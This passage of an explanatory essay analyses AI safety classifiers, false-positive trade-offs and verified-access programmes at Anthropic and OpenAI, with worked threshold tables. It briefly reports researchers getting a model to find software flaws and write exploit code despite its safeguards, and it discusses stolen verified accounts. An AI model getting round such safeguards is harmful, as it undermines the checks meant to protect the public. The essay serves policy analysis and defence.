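The reversal was the better choice for legitimate users, because switching them to a good model does little harm if they know about it, while suspicion of silent switching affects everyone in the field. It did not settle whether Anthropic should restrict this subject. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop the whole category.

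### A stricter cybersecurity gate in July

A second dispute began the next day, 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

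The order came after Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

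If that is right, blocking this technique prevents almost no harm, so *H* is close to zero. Anthropic still trained the classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would wrongly flag more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, the day after the government lifted its controls.

The new classifier's main benefit was probably that it allowed the model to return. The government may also have seen the technique as a warning that the same approach could expose more dangerous abilities. Anthropic answers that the safety margin worked, since the technique only got the model to do routine defensive work that the company had blocked out of caution.

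The 99% applies to one specific technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier handles variations on it. Anthropic also gave no figure for the extra false positives. If they amount to 0.1% of ordinary coding requests, 1,000 in every million would fall back, for a total loss of 100 units. With *H* at 1,000, the classifier would have to prevent one harmful answer in ten million requests to offset that loss. That is easy if the technique can lead to real harm, but impossible if other models give the same help.

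### How the biology update cut fallbacks

A developer can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, which lets more harmful requests through, or by building a detector that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's biology update of 7 August did some of both.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the classifier's scores for harmless biology requests form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for dual-use requests form the same curve around a higher average. These numbers are invented, but the last column is calculated from them.

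| Classifier | Threshold | Average dual-use score | Harmless flagged | Dual-use flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, as at launch | −0.55 | 1.5 | 71% | 98% |
| Threshold raised only | 1.25 | 1.5 | 11% | 60% |
| Threshold raised, better separation | 1.25 | 3.3 | 11% | 98% |

Both changes cut mistaken flags by 85%. Raising the threshold alone lets through 40% of dual-use requests, while the retrained classifier in the last row lets through 2%, the same share as at launch.

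The change Anthropic describes is closer to the last row. The company rewrote the rules to include detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulting internal and external experts on them, and retrained using new data based on those rules. In its diagram of the update, the boundary moves so that more harmless requests pass. According to the caption, the classifier has also become better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones.

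In a test, the new classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research. That supports this account, because a classifier with only a raised threshold would probably have failed the test. But "generally" could mean 98% or 80%, and Anthropic didn't say how much of the improvement came from each change. An outsider could get some idea by repeating the 120 exam questions. If separation improved, blocks should almost disappear in high-school biology but stay common in virology. If Anthropic only raised the threshold, blocks should fall in both.

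Anthropic has described the 85% drop in two ways. In August, it said biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% across its products. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on 1 September with the next version of the model, it said the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the August claim is right and every dual-use request still falls back, dual-use requests made up at most about 15% of biology fallbacks at launch. If only the September claim is right, total biology fallbacks fell by less than 85%.

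Neither version changed much for professional biologists. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The update mainly helped doctors, nurses and people with questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework.

Fable 5.1 brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic says both that the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives and that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different claims, because interventions also include correct flags. Part of the drop comes from Anthropic now allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. A request to look for flaws that Fable 5 diverted in July may have been correctly flagged under the old rules. Allowing it now is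 a change of policy and doesn't show that the classifier makes fewer errors.

### When the threshold depends on who asks

Harmful and legitimate requests can be separated only so far, because some are identical. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect against. In cybersecurity, a hired tester and a criminal both try to break into a system. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation, and that it would block such requests on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to known good actors.

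Under verified access, a user proves something about themselves or their employer, and the developer applies a more lenient gate. Anthropic and OpenAI each run one such programme for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

| Programme | Who can get in | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals who verify their identity, companies that request access for a whole team, and some researchers by invitation | Verified users keep the more capable model for high-risk security work; invited researchers may get more permissive models |
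| OpenAI, Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Security teams that apply | Looser cybersecurity safeguards, first on Opus and Sonnet models and later on Mythos models |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals who apply | Biology safeguards designed for professional research |

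The table draws on OpenAI's guide from the time of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and Anthropic's pages on its Mythos models, including *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Anthropic became more selective about which safeguards it switches off in its biology programme. At launch, it planned to give approved researchers Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed. By September, it was offering Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adapted to professional research and all other safeguards in place.

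Verification changes the inputs to the earlier formula for the score threshold. It should lower the base rate, *π*. It also raises *c*, the loss from a mistaken refusal, because it selects people who work on the restricted subject. In the table, *H* is 1,000. The last row assumes that thieves control 1 in 1,000 verified accounts and that a tenth of their requests are harmful.

| Who asks | Harmful requests | Cost of a mistaken refusal | Block above a score of |
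|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Verified users | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Verified users who need the subject for work | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.998 |
| The same users, with some stolen accounts | 1.1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.98 |

*H* may change too, because a trained virologist with a laboratory can do more with a dangerous answer than most people can. If *H* is ten times higher, that cancels the effect of a base rate ten times lower, and the threshold should stay the same. This is a reason to be more cautious about verified access in biology than in cybersecurity, and the two companies seem to agree. OpenAI lets individual programmers verify themselves for security work but accepts only selected institutions for biology.

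### The costs of checking people

Verified access leaves out people who do legitimate work but have no suitable employer. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, yet its life-science programme requires an institution with a service agreement. A student, a retired scientist or a small laboratory abroad may not qualify. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the government to add others.

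Even people who qualify may have to wait. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers in the following weeks. Twelve weeks later, it had enrolled its first participants. Anthropic told other researchers in biology and chemistry that they would remain limited to Opus models for the time being.

Verification can make things worse for legitimate users who remain unverified. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests about breaking into systems, and ten of them (0.1%) are harmful. If 90% of the legitimate requests move to a verified programme, the public gate receives the other 999 and the same ten harmful ones. The harmful share rises to about 1%, which justifies a stricter public gate even though the remaining legitimate users have not changed their behaviour.

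Identity checks also have drawbacks. People must hand over personal information, and the checks establish identity but not intent. OpenAI's company route can cover an entire team by default, so OpenAI relies on the employer to know its staff. A rule that depends on a fact the developer can't check, as the export order in June did, can shut out everyone.

Developers also want records of what people ask, so that they can spot attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic required all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be kept for 30 days, and said it would also use the data to find false positives. Some customers wouldn't accept this. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on abstract puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions. In September, Anthropic announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud, where the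 customer's staff do any human review by default.

Stolen accounts undermine verified access most directly, because they give it to the wrong person. In the example above, one stolen account in 1,000 raises the share of harmful requests elevenfold, back to about the level of the general public. The incentive to steal or buy an account also grows as the public gate gets stricter. Attackers already go to some trouble to get ordinary accounts, and according to Anthropic, distillation often involves thousands of fake ones. An identity check makes fake accounts harder to create, but it doesn't stop someone from using a stolen or bought account unless the developer repeats the check or notices a change in behaviour.

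Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how many verified accounts attackers have taken over. Both limit what an attacker could do with one. OpenAI still holds verified users to its usage policies, and Anthropic lifts restrictions only in the subject for which it approved the user. An attacker who stole an Anthropic account approved for biology would get the more permissive safeguards in biology but would still face the cybersecurity gate.
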